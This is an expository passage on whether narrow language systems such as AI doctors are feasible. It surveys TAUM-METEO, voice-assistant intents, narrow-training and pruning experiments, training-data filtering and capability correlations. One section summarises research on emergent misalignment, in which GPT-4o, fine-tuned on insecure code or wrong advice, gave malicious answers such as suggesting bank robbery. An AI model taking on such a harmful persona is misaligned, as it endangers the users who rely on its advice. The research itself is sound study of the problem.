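The clearest success of a narrow language system is TAUM-METEO, which translated Canadian weather bulletins from English into French. *The Development of Automated Translation Systems in Canada* (Kittredge, 1981) reports that by 1973 TAUM, a research group at the University of Montreal, had an experimental translator for general English. Its grammar was still incomplete, but already too large for any machine to hold in working memory. So the group turned to weather bulletins, which have their own sublanguage, and delivered a working system in 1976.

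To translate the forecast "Sunny with cloudy periods today" into French, METEO first looked up each word in a dictionary that labelled it by grammar and meaning, so that "sunny" was a weather condition and "today" a time. Nearly every forecast sentence belonged to one of five types. For a sentence about the state of the sky, the rules required a condition and allowed three additions: a change or qualification, a place and a time. Once METEO had fitted the words into this pattern, it substituted French words, put them in French order and corrected the endings.

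METEO translated more than 80% of sentences in this way and sent the rest to a human translator's screen. It rejected a sentence, rather than attempt a translation, if even one word was missing from its dictionary or the structure was unfamiliar. Most rejected sentences had spelling, punctuation or layout errors. Kittredge put the load at about 30,000 words a day, while *Recent Canadian Experience in Machine Translation* (Macklovitch, 1984) put it at just over 11,000. By either figure, METEO took over a substantial amount of work, which was so repetitive that bored translators had been making mistakes.

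METEO could not translate a sentence from Winnipeg that told people in or near an area to be "on the lookout for these severe weather conditions" and to watch for further warnings. In dangerous weather, forecasters dropped their clipped style and wrote ordinary English. Such sentences made up less than 1% of a typical text, and Kittredge reasonably thought it more efficient to leave them to a person than to enlarge the program. But readers needed these sentences most, so a narrow system can cover 99% of a text and still miss much of what matters.

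METEO dealt with this safely because the forecaster's style changed along with the weather. A full sentence with an ordinary verb did not fit the program's grammar, so it detected the problem at once. A patient who says that church is two hours uses the same grammar as when she talks about her pills, so she gives no such signal. There was also time for a person to step in, since the old translation service had allowed 30 minutes for a bulletin. By 2022–23, the Government of Canada aimed to complete 90% of the most urgent weather translations within two minutes, which leaves much less time to hand one over to a person.

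TAUM next tried to extend the approach to the maintenance manuals of a new coastal patrol aircraft, beginning with hydraulics. The manuals contained about 90 million words. Four specialist translators would have needed ten years to finish them, and the aircraft would have been obsolete by then.

Macklovitch, who had worked at TAUM, gives the command "Remove fitting and drain plug" as an example of what went wrong. A mechanic knows to remove two things, a fitting and a drain plug. A program might equally parse it as two commands, to remove the fitting and then drain the plug. To rule this out, somebody had to record in the dictionary entry for "drain" that people drain tanks and reservoirs but not plugs. The manuals contained a great many distinctions like this, and linguists had to find each one by studying the texts.

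In an independent evaluation in 1980, the system produced no translation for about a third of the sentences, titles and table entries. The evaluators rated its translations of the rest at about 80% of the quality of human drafts. Including revision, machine translation cost 18.3 cents a word and human translation cost 14.5 cents. The dictionary was a bigger problem than this gap, which might have closed with practice. One person could add only about 450 terms a year, at roughly $49 each, so adding 20,000 terms would have taken about 44 years. The system also needed five to six million words of suitable text a year to pay for its staff, more than the government's translation bureau had. TAUM disbanded in September 1981.

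### Which failures came from hand-writing

The aircraft manuals are poor evidence for step 2. They meet Kittredge's conditions for a good sublanguage, since specialists write them for specialists, on one subject and for one purpose. Knowing that nobody drains a plug is part of knowing hydraulics. The project failed because its own field contained more facts than a few linguists could write down at a reasonable cost. Macklovitch blamed the combination of a complex sublanguage and the technology of the time, and still thought the method suitable for simpler texts.

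Broader systems were no better. The translation bureau also tested three commercial translation systems, which were cheaper to run and used much less detailed dictionaries. They nearly always produced a translation, but the revisers found the results so hard to correct that they often started again from the English. In 1981, a careful narrow system was arguably more useful than these, even with its gaps.

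Learning from text removed much of the cost of writing rules and facts by hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places the shift to statistical methods between the late 1980s and about 1995. Researchers had annotators mark the structure of many real sentences, and programs extracted 10,000 or more grammar rules from these, with estimates of how common each one was. Earlier researchers had written a few hundred rules themselves. A program trained on enough manuals could presumably learn the fact about drain plugs in a similar way, without anyone paying $49 for it. As of 2014, though, statistical systems still handled meaning rather superficially. A typical one might extract the date, place and victims of an attack from a news report.

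Learning helps less with the Winnipeg sentence. A program trained only on routine forecasts has seen few warnings, and making it larger will not show it more. Someone could add warnings to the training text, but they would first have to anticipate that warnings mattered. This problem comes from narrow scope itself, and it reappeared in systems that learned most of their language skills.

### Intents and slots

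The voice assistants that spread with smartphones in the 2010s were mostly designed around *intents* and *slots*. An intent is a type of request the system supports, and slots are the details it needs to carry out that request. In "Wake me at six tomorrow," the intent is to set an alarm, and "six" and "tomorrow" fill the slots for time and date.

1. A classifier, trained on examples of each intent, chooses one from a fixed list. Here it chooses "set an alarm".
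2. A second model picks out the words that fill the slots: "six" for the time and "tomorrow" for the date.
3. If a slot is empty or unclear, the assistant asks a prepared question, such as whether the user means morning or evening.
4. Ordinary software sets the alarm, and the assistant puts the details into a prepared reply.

Users of a single-subject system can word their requests freely, but only for purposes the designers have listed. This works well for alarms, and a pharmacy could use it for repeat prescriptions. "Wake me in time for the school run" is also a request for an alarm, but it causes trouble because the time depends on facts about the family that the system has no slot for.

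A basic classifier assigns every request to something on its list, even when nothing fits, so designers have to add a way for it to reject requests. Larson, Mahendran, Peper and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, built a test of this called CLINC150. It contains 22,500 requests covering 150 intents in ten areas, such as banking and travel, and another 1,200 requests that fit none of the intents. The team tried several classifiers and two main ways of rejecting requests, either training on some unsupported requests as an extra category or rejecting any request that the classifier labelled with low confidence.

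The best classifier used BERT, a language model from Google. With the confidence method, it assigned about 96% of the supported requests to the right intent but rejected only about 52% of the unsupported ones. With the extra category, the figures were about 97% and 40%. Newer classifiers do better. BERT had learned its English from books and Wikipedia, which made this classifier a specialised model with broad pretraining, so neither hand-written rules nor narrow pretraining explains the result. Its training on the task taught it to tell 150 kinds of request apart but did little to teach it to recognise requests of any other kind.

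In the earlier clinic example, where 5% of turns fell outside the field and the system detected nine in ten of them, about 90% of 20-turn conversations had no missed remarks. At BERT's detection rate of 52%, only about 62% would. This is only an illustration of how much the result depends on the detection rate, because BERT's figure comes from requests to a banking assistant rather than remarks to a doctor.

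In a study published in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Miner, Milstein, Schueller and colleagues (2016) spoke nine statements about mental health, violence and physical illness to four assistants (Siri, Google Now, Samsung's S Voice and Microsoft's Cortana) on 68 phones. Siri and Google Now referred users who said "I want to commit suicide" to a prevention helpline. Only Cortana gave a helpline for "I was raped", and none of the four recognised "I was beaten up by my husband". Google Now, S Voice and Cortana recognised none of the physical complaints (S Voice answered "My head hurts" with "It's on your shoulders"), while Siri directed users who reported a heart attack to emergency services.

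These statements are short and use common words, so the assistants could have responded properly without encyclopedic knowledge if somebody had put the statements on the list. Apple added a response to "I was raped" soon after the test appeared. The fix required no new theory of language, which supports Woods's idea of closing gaps one by one. But researchers found this gap only after the assistants had been in wide use for several years, and anyone who had said those words to Siri in the meantime had got no useful help.

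### What people bring to a system that accepts anything

People now talk to general chatbots about health, learning and feelings, and these conversations show much more clearly what they want to talk about. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues (2025) used a model to sort about 1.1 million messages by topic. About 10% asked for tutoring or teaching, nearly 6% concerned health, fitness, beauty or self-care, and about 2% concerned relationships and personal reflection. These shares are small, but the total is so large that each could support a service of its own.

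In *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship*, Anthropic (2025) classified 2.9% of conversations with its Claude models as emotional, including coaching and counselling. The subjects ranged from careers and relationships to loneliness and the meaning of existence. Some of the longer conversations began as counselling or coaching and turned into companionship. One would expect this range if therapy is further from a sublanguage than medicine or tutoring.

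Health conversations also extend beyond medicine. OpenAI (2026), in *AI as a Healthcare Ally*, reported that more than 5% of ChatGPT messages worldwide were about healthcare, and that nearly two million a week were about health insurance, including bills and comparing plans. Someone choosing an insurance plan needs help with money and contracts as well as illness. Still, insurance messages are a small fraction of all health messages, and a company could deliberately add insurance to a medical assistant.

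Step 2 depends on how often a conversation about health, schoolwork or feelings requires knowledge from another field, and none of these reports gives that number. Chatterji and colleagues put each message under a single topic. The sentence about water pills and church would count as health, and so would a plain question about the dose. The 6% figure therefore doesn't show how much general knowledge the answers required.

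Counting mixed conversations on a general chatbot would not quite settle the matter either, because people mention more when they know a program accepts anything, and people who use a narrow one learn to keep to its subject. Tennant noticed database users adapting in this way and proposed putting a human interpreter between the users and the program, recording what the users say when nothing limits them, and comparing it with what the program can handle. A clinic could do this with a nurse typing the replies. Two readers could then mark every turn that the nurse could not have answered properly from medical knowledge alone. The share of marked turns would estimate *p* directly, and the rate at which new kinds of remark kept appearing would show whether Woods's closure could be reached.

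## Experiments on training and extracting narrow skills

Counting the outside remarks in a clinic would test step 2. Step 3 holds that a model able to deal with such remarks must be general. To test it, researchers can train a network on a single skill and see whether it learns, or take a general network and try to remove everything except that skill.

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tried both training and extracting narrow skills. They began by observing that the best AI system in any one field is now usually a general one, so the models that are best at programming also know about Roman history and home cooking. This may be because one general model is convenient for many customers, or because networks have trouble learning or storing one skill apart from the others. They studied the second possibility.

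### Learning the parts before the whole

The main task in the experiments is a puzzle about odd and even numbers. It doesn't involve language, but the researchers know exactly which skills it requires and how those skills fit together, which nobody knows for a medical consultation.

In a small version of the puzzle, the network sees three switches, A, B and C, followed by nine digits that are each 0 or 1. Three of the digits belong to each switch. If one switch is on, the network has to answer whether its digits include an odd or an even number of 1s. If several are on, it has to count the 1s in all their digits together. Suppose that A's digits are 1 0 0, B's are 1 1 0 and C's are 1 1 1:

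| Switches on | Digits that matter | Number of 1s | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 0 0 | 1 | odd |
| B | 1 1 0 | 2 | even |
| C | 1 1 1 | 3 | odd |
| A, B and C | all nine | 6 | even |

The network can get the last row right in two ways. It can count the 1s in all nine digits, or it can reuse its answers to the first three rows, since odd plus even plus odd makes even. It has to learn from examples which digits belong to which switch.

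The experiment used four switches and 64 digits, with four digits per switch, so the combined task depended on 16 digits. Michaud and his co-workers trained 40 small networks on equal shares of the four simple tasks and the combined one. Of these, 27 learned the combined task within two billion examples, typically needing no more than 200 million. The team then trained 40 networks on the combined task alone, and none learned it within two billion examples.

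This is because finding only some of the digits doesn't improve the network's accuracy. A network that has found 15 of the 16 digits still does no better than chance, because the missing digit changes the answer half the time. The network therefore has to search about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 digits from 64, with no sign of whether it is getting closer. Each simple task uses only four digits, which can be chosen in about 635,000 ways. A network that learns the simple tasks first then has to combine only four answers.

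Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first layer of neurons solves the simple tasks and the second layer combines them. It fits this explanation that networks with only one such layer learned more slowly and less reliably, with 19 of 40 succeeding. But 19 is still far more than none, so the simple tasks must also help in some other way.

The experiment shows that a narrow skill can require broader training. The four extra tasks that helped were all components of the combined one, and the experiment included no unrelated tasks. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) studies an earlier version of the puzzle in which the skills are independent. In its mathematical model, a network learns each skill at a speed proportional to the share of training examples that use it, and the model predicted when a small network would learn each one.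 If skills are independent like this, training on the others does not help a network learn the one that is wanted.

So how much broad training an AI doctor needs depends on how much medical conversation relies on more basic skills, such as guessing at motives or keeping track of dates. It probably relies on many of them. But real consultations would also include plenty of easy examples, such as a patient saying how long she has had a cough, so training on consultations alone would be much less extreme than training on the 16-digit task alone.

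The researchers call the task "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear how strong the effect is elsewhere. They add that in many fields people train successful models only on data from that field, and that self-driving cars don't need training on a wide range of text. But self-driving cars provide little evidence about AI doctors, tutors and therapists, because a car does not have to understand what its passengers tell it about their families.

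### Cutting a general network down

Perhaps engineers could train a network broadly and then remove the skills they do not want, so that patients would use only the narrowed network.

To test this, Michaud and his co-workers trained networks on two separate families of puzzles and tried to keep the combined task from one family while losing the other. They gave each neuron a score for how much it mattered to the wanted task:

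score = | average error with the neuron − average error without it |.

They then deleted the neurons with the lowest scores. Accuracy fell quickly, so they trained the remaining network for another 1,000 steps on the wanted task, enough to repair the skill but not to learn it from scratch. In many networks, a little training could still recover part of the unwanted skill even after they had deleted as many neurons as they could without losing the wanted one. In other networks, which differed only in their random starting point or size, the deletions removed the unwanted skill and kept the wanted one.

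Skills overlap like this partly because ordinary training rewards only right answers, so it doesn't push a network to keep its skills in separate neurons. A network may also need to represent more features than it has neurons. It can do this through *superposition*, in which each feature is a different mixture of activity in the same neurons. Two neurons can then represent three features, but deleting either neuron damages more than one feature.

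A *group-sparsity penalty* gives the network the missing incentive. The team trained the network further on the wanted task, but now made it minimise

error + λ × (sum of the sizes of all neurons),

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. A neuron's size is the square root of the sum of its squared connection strengths, so a neuron with connections of 3 and 4 has size 5. The only way to avoid paying for a neuron is to shrink all its connections to zero. Unlike a penalty on the squares themselves, this one keeps pulling just as hard when the neuron is already small. A neuron that serves only the unwanted task does nothing to reduce the error, so the penalty shrinks it away. After 10,000 steps of this, the researchers could delete more neurons than before, and they could not recover the unwanted task however many or few they deleted.

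They next tried more natural material. For recognising handwritten even digits, pruning a large network gave better results than distilling it into a small one or training a small one from scratch. For language models, they chose the skill of predicting Python code and compared three ways of getting a small model:

- prune Llama-3.2-1B, a general-purpose model from Meta with about a billion parameters, and retrain it on Python;
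- train a new model on Python from scratch;
- train a new model on Python to copy the predictions of a Llama model with eight billion parameters.

For a given model size and amount of Python text, the pruned models predicted code substantially better than the others. The group-sparsity penalty was less useful here than in the puzzles, because pruning and retraining alone was more efficient.

After the model was retrained, deleting components at random had worked about as well as deleting the ones that seemed least important for Python. This suggests that the model has no separate set of Python components, but the evidence is weak because the team had to estimate importance with a shortcut. The estimates matched the measured effects fairly well for neurons (a correlation of 0.80) but hardly at all for the channels that carry information between layers (0.05). Some of the targeted deletions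 may therefore have been close to random.

A bigger gap, which the researchers acknowledge, is that they tested the pruned language models only on Python, so nobody knows whether the models had become narrow. The comparison also leaves out the general text used to train Llama. Pruning is efficient for a company that already has a general model, but it does not help anyone who proposes to build only narrow ones.

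Whether extraction can work in principle may depend on what general ability consists of. Michaud and his co-workers point out that if a model is a large collection of separate skills, engineers should be able to transfer the ones they want. If it relies on one general method of reasoning, it could be hard to make a narrow system as strong as a general one.

### Small models with a child's vocabulary

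*TinyStories* (Eldan and Li, 2023) limited the range of things that small models had to write about. At the time, models with around 125 million parameters could rarely stay coherent for more than a few words. Eldan and Li wondered whether English itself was too hard for these models, or whether the enormous range of facts in their training text was taking up too much of their capacity.

For the TinyStories paper, Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li listed about 1,500 words that a typical three- or four-year-old would know. They then asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write short stories in simple words. Each request included a random verb, noun and adjective from the list, such as "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient", so that the stories would vary. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters, trained only on these stories, could write several paragraphs of fluent English.

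In one test story, Jane tastes Tom's soup and makes a face. A model with 28 million parameters continued the story sensibly. The soup is too bitter, and Tom apologises and finds Jane some bread and cheese. In the continuation by GPT-2 XL, a general model more than 50 times larger, Tom tells Jane that soup has to be "fresh like your daughter".

The models learned to write grammatically more easily than they learned to make sense. GPT-4 graded their stories out of ten, and the narrowest 12-layer model scored 6.2 for grammar but 4.8 for consistency with the start of the story. One of the best models scored 8.6 for grammar and 9.3 for consistency. In another test, a girl called Lucy climbs a ladder, the ladder falls, and she is stuck at the top of a wall when a park ranger calls out to her. A model with 8.3 million parameters continued the story in fluent sentences, but it wrote that Lucy was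 trying to reach the top of the ladder and that the ranger helped her do so, when she needed help getting down from the wall.

Larger models made fewer such mistakes. One with 33 million parameters, still tiny by the standards of the time, correctly answered most of the test questions on facts, reasoning and keeping track of the story.

TinyStories is strong evidence that fluent English does not require encyclopedic knowledge. But its models are not really narrow in the sense that matters for step 3. The stories contain few facts about any one thing, yet they cover food, weather, pets, quarrels, disappointment and most of the rest of a small child's life. This broad, shallow knowledge resembles what a listener needed to understand the remark about church. The result therefore suggests that a medical model could acquire its outside knowledge with few resources, but it does not show that the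 model could do without that knowledge.

Two general models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, also wrote all the training stories, and one of them graded the results, presumably with some bias toward its own style. The trained models could be small because the general models had already determined what went into their training data.

Later work has improved these models without making them much broader. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) describes models with 1.25 million to 35 million parameters that beat the 33-million-parameter TinyStories model on originality, coherence, grammar and quality, partly because they split text using a vocabulary designed for simple stories. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025), which uses the original TinyStories data to study how models work internally, warns that such text limits how complex the models' behaviour can become.

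In *Once Upon a Time* (2025), practice at writing stories did not make up for a lack of pretraining. A larger model acted as a teacher and scored the stories of small models. Those with more pretraining wrote better stories both before and after this practice. One with little pretraining learned to write longer stories, but its scores stayed close to zero. Developers of educational tools tend to start with a pretrained model for reasons like this. For example, *Children's English Reading Story Generation via Supervised Fine-Tuning of Compact LLMs* (2026) uses compact language models with further training on reading material, which makes them specialised rather than narrow.

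Narrow training has done better on tasks that do not involve conversation. For *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) needed a program to mark which words in a document were medical, a task closer to filling in a patient's notes than to finding out why she skips her pills. They pretrained a 224-million-parameter model on equal parts medical papers and educational web pages. It scored 0.894 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while a general model with 395 million parameters scored 0.812. Much of the smaller model's training text was not medical, but the result shows that a smaller, more specialised model can do better on a closely defined task.

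### Removing one field

Rathi and Radford wanted the labelling program for a larger experiment, in which they tried to build language models that knew everything except medicine. They were interested in keeping dangerous knowledge out of models and used medicine as a harmless stand-in. A model that speaks normally but knows no medicine is also useful for testing whether language skill can be separated from expertise.

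They removed medical words and phrases from the training text, because a model can learn from fragments in documents about other subjects. GPT-2, for instance, learned some French from quotations in English web pages. They then trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on the remaining text.

The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their scores fell slightly in biology but did not noticeably change in other sciences or in non-science subjects. They could still follow ordinary instructions, but they answered health questions with sentences such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". The filter worked better on larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered model predicted medical text only about as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

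In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) had earlier done something similar with larger models and a smaller field. They removed documents about the kinds of biology that might help someone make a weapon, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. Their strictest filter removed any document with enough suspicious keywords, which came to between 8% and 9% of all documents. The models knew very little about the missing subject, with some scores no better than chance, but they did as well as an unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, everyday physical reasoning and reading. The ignorance was also hard to undo, as the models still lagged behind the unfiltered one after 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material.

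The same researchers then put a summary of a relevant biology paper in front of each question, and the filtered models did well. They had learned from general text how to read and draw simple conclusions, and could do so in a subject that their training had left out. The team had designed the questions to be trivial for anyone with the summary, but the result still shows that a model can understand statements about a field without expert knowledge of it. An AI doctor would need roughly this kind of understanding of bus timetables and church services.

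In both experiments the filter was separate from the model. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to store what it learned about biology in a few components reserved for it in each layer. The model had 254 million parameters, and they trained it on English Wikipedia, where biology made up 3.7% of the text.

1. When the model read an article labelled as biology, only the reserved components could change.
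2. When it read an article that was clearly about something else, the reserved components were switched off, so the rest of the model learned to work without them.
3. When it read the remaining articles, which had no such label, training went on as normal.
4. At the end, the researchers set the reserved components to zero.

The finished model was worse at predicting biology text than models that had never seen the biology articles, probably because other articles contain some biology too. A companion experiment with English and Spanish stories helps explain this. Once labelled Spanish stories had started to change the reserved components, unlabelled ones mostly changed the same components without instruction. The Wikipedia model needed only about 5% more computing to reach the same general ability. Skills that overlap after ordinary training can therefore be kept apart if engineers plan for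 it from the start, at least in small models.

Related fields were harder to protect. Simply leaving out the biology articles made the model worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental science, much as leaving out medicine had made Rathi and Radford's models somewhat worse at biology. An AI doctor probably doesn't need most of its programming knowledge, but it would be worse at medicine without biology.

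None of this shows that a model can keep one field and lose the rest. Removing biology tests whether everything else depends on biology, while an AI doctor that knows only medicine would require medicine not to depend on everything else. Dependence can run in only one direction. In the parity puzzle, a network needed the simple tasks to learn the combined one, but not the reverse.

The reserved components in the Wikipedia model depend on the rest in the same one-sided way. When the model reads about biology, it also uses all its other components. Keeping only the biology components would leave one attention head (a component that relates words to each other) and 64 other units per layer, which presumably could not produce a sentence.

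O'Brien and colleagues also kept over 90% of their documents, including whatever the models needed to learn about wallets, weddings and buses. Keeping only medicine would mean removing nearly all of those documents. Even if a model could lose any single field without harm, it might not be able to lose 50 at once, because several fields may teach the same basic skill.

The removal experiments are therefore strong evidence against one reading of step 3, that a model must be expert in everything to converse well. They don't count against the weaker reading, that it must have broad everyday knowledge. A direct test would be to train a model on medicine and ordinary life, filter out fields such as programming, engineering and advanced chemistry, and see how well it handled real patients. We would learn far more about AI doctors from this than from removing one field at a time.

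Another of Rathi and Radford's experiments bears on whether a narrow system will notice when a patient leaves its field. They trained their models to decline health questions and answer everything else. The models originally trained without medical words learned this better than an unfiltered model did, probably because unfamiliar words are easy to detect. But they had trouble distinguishing one branch of medicine from another. A narrow medical model might similarly detect that "church" was outside its field but be unable to tell whether it mattered.

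### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

All these experiments concern what a model knows or can do. Its general manner, such as whether it tries to help people, seems much harder to change in only one field. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*.

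Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment with bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law, education and car maintenance. For each field, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set of answers and asked it 44 unrelated questions. Correct answers did not make the model broadly misaligned, but every set of wrong answers did, and the subtly wrong ones made it slightly more misaligned than the obviously wrong ones. After training on bad advice about cars, for instance, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

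The team then looked for internal features that had become more active in the misaligned models. One corresponded to a "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned copies made them behave better. They argue that the model had learned to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, and that training on wrong advice made it more likely to imitate a bad one.

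Later studies support this. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, they found many stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews evidence that training on different narrow tasks changes overlapping parts of a model, and concludes that the relevant part exists before any harmful fine-tuning. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports the effect even in a model with only half a billion parameters.

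This is not strong evidence for step 3, even though training in one field changed behaviour in all of them. The model that learned bad advice about cars did not learn any law. It picked up a general tendency to be harmful, which takes no particular knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but works poorly for broad tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. So a model's medical knowledge could be fairly separate from its other knowledge even though its honesty with patients is tied to its honesty with everyone else.

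The experiments also start from general-purpose models, so they cannot show what would happen to a narrow one. A model trained only on consultations would have seen few villains in its training data and might have no such character to revert to. It would also have learned less about cruelty, which would be a drawback for an AI therapist whose client describes a manipulative husband.

How far the harm spreads, and how easily it can be reversed, is still in dispute:

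- Wang and colleagues could remove the misalignment caused by insecure code with about 200 harmless examples. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw an even faster recovery in a model that had learned risky financial advice, but most of it disappeared when they made the good answers as short as the bad ones.
- Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the spread as broad but uneven across questions. They varied the training schedule in the hope of teaching the narrow task without the broad harm, and found no strong examples of this.
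- Mixing harmless examples into the training data prevents the problem in some studies and not in others. According to *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?*, much of the disagreement comes from the standard test, whose results change substantially when the questions are longer.

The basic effect still appeared in these checks, including in Rao and colleagues' own experiments. So anyone who fine-tunes a general model to teach fractions should test how it behaves when a pupil talks about something else, especially if some of the training answers might be wrong.

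## Whether language abilities vary together in models and in the brain

These experiments changed one model at a time, and most of the models were small. We can also examine step 3 by comparing the hundreds of models that developers have released. Models that score high on medical questions also do well on history, pronouns and arithmetic, as we would expect if talking well about medicine requires a general ability. But neuroscientists find that people handle language and reasoning in largely separate parts of the brain, and some people who have lost most of their language can still solve problems in logic or arithmetic.

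### One number for many scores

Suppose that four models take three tests, with these results in per cent:

| Model | Pronouns | Medicine | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 70 | 70 | 40 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 70 |

The scores mostly rise together, so one overall grade for each model could reconstruct most of the table. The main errors would be in arithmetic, where B beats C although C is better at everything else. The best possible grade accounts for about 92% of the variance, which measures how much the scores differ from model to model. If the three tests were unrelated, it would account for only a third.

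*Factor analysis*, which psychologists developed to study human intelligence, looks for hidden grades of this kind, called factors. The 92% comes from a simpler relative, *principal component analysis*, whose best grade is the first component. If *k* tests all have the same correlation *r* with each other (0 for unrelated scores, 1 for scores that rise in perfect step), the first component's share of the variance is

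(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*.

Even unrelated tests give a share of 20% when there are five of them and 10% when there are ten, so shares from different studies are only roughly comparable.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. Every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. Among people, the average correlation is 0.45 to 0.50 and the general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance.

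One of the 12 tests covered health. Models' scores on it correlated at 0.98 with their scores on law, business ethics and philosophy, at 0.95 with US history, and at 0.90 with WinoGrande, the pronoun test. The correlation with one set of elementary mathematics questions was weaker, at 0.59. A model that does well on health questions will therefore almost always do well on history too.

One dimension also dominates in other studies, though its share of the variance differs. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Yangjun Ruan and colleagues used a few components to predict how models would do on further tasks. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), their first component accounted for about 80% of the variance across 77 models, and the first three accounted for 96.7%. *A Neuropsychologically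 Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten tests. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a lower share of about half, using the data behind the group's index of 39 benchmarks.

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found less unity among abilities. They analysed 29 models' scores on 27 tasks and needed three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension (33% of the variance), text prediction (31%) and reasoning (17%). Scores on BLiMP, a grammar test, depended heavily on the text-prediction factor (a loading of 0.80) and hardly at all on reasoning (−0.09). The text-prediction and reasoning factors correlated at only 0.22, which could be chance with so few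 models. This looks like evidence that grammar is separate from reasoning.

But the other three tests on the text-prediction factor measured text prediction directly. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions tends to make it worse at predicting text, and in Burnell's sample the models fine-tuned this way were better at reasoning. The split may therefore partly reflect which models had been fine-tuned. Comprehension is also more relevant to an AI doctor than grammar is, and comprehension had a correlation of 0.51 with reasoning.

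The newer *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) analyzed 858 individual questions from six benchmarks instead of whole tests, and found separate factors for quantitative reasoning, everyday procedural common sense and resistance to common misconceptions. If common sense does vary separately from mathematics, it may be possible to build a medical model that has common sense without advanced mathematics. However, the top questions on each factor came mostly from a single benchmark, so the factors may partly reflect how each benchmark words its questions.

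### How separate skills could rise together

Medical and legal skill can correlate across models even if they share nothing inside a network. Large libraries usually have more medical books and more law books than small ones, so the two counts correlate, but a fire in the medical section would leave the law books unharmed. Similarly, a developer's spending on more parameters and training text could improve both skills. If this spending accounts for 80% of the variance in each score and the rest is unrelated, the two scores will correlate at 0.8.

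Epoch AI describes two possibilities: a "deep" world, where one underlying ability governs performance on everything, and a "contingent" world, where developers do separate work on each skill because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both. Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent world in the second component of its analysis, which it named "Claudiness". Anthropic's Claude models of the time did well at operating computers but were not exceptional at advanced mathematics, which seemed to match Anthropic's priorities.

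Model size explains part of the correlation between abilities. Ilić and Gignac found that a model's number of parameters correlated at 0.54 with its general factor score, accounting for about 29% of the variance. Scores rose steeply up to about ten billion parameters and slowly after that. Similar training may explain some of the rest, since most of these models learned from overlapping collections of web text and their developers used similar methods.

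Correlations will also be high in any sample that spans several years because, as Epoch AI points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to correct for this with 19 models and five tests. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance before the correction. After Krakauer subtracted the steady improvement over time from each score, it accounted for 77%, and the average correlation was 0.71. Improvement over time therefore does not explain all of the correlation either, though models released in the same month can still differ in size and in the quality of their training text.

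Krakauer also saw hints that models were becoming more specialised. On a set of four tests, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among the four released after September 2024, when developers began to train models for long chains of reasoning. With so few models in the later group, the drop could easily be due to chance.

The experiments that removed medicine or biology from the training text are better evidence than any of these correlations, because they show what happens when a developer tries to separate the skills. Rathi and Radford's models trained without medical text would be clear exceptions to the 0.98 correlation between health and law in Ilić and Gignac's sample. That correlation is so high partly because hardly anyone releases such models.

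These samples also consist almost entirely of models trained on broad text, so their scores cannot show how a model trained only on consultations would perform.

### Language and reasoning in the brain

Human abilities also correlate, yet the brain seems to use different areas for different abilities. Evelina Fedorenko, a neuroscientist at MIT, and her colleagues locate the brain's *language network* by scanning people while they read sentences and then lists of made-up words, and identifying the areas that respond more strongly to the sentences. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) summarises this work, which has found that the network responds to both grammar and word meanings, whether people hear or read the words, and in different languages. It does not respond in the same way to mathematics, music or computer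 code.

Other brain networks handle much of what people do with language. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) lists three: the multiple-demand network for mathematics and logic, a network for reasoning about other people's minds, and one for reasoning about physical objects.

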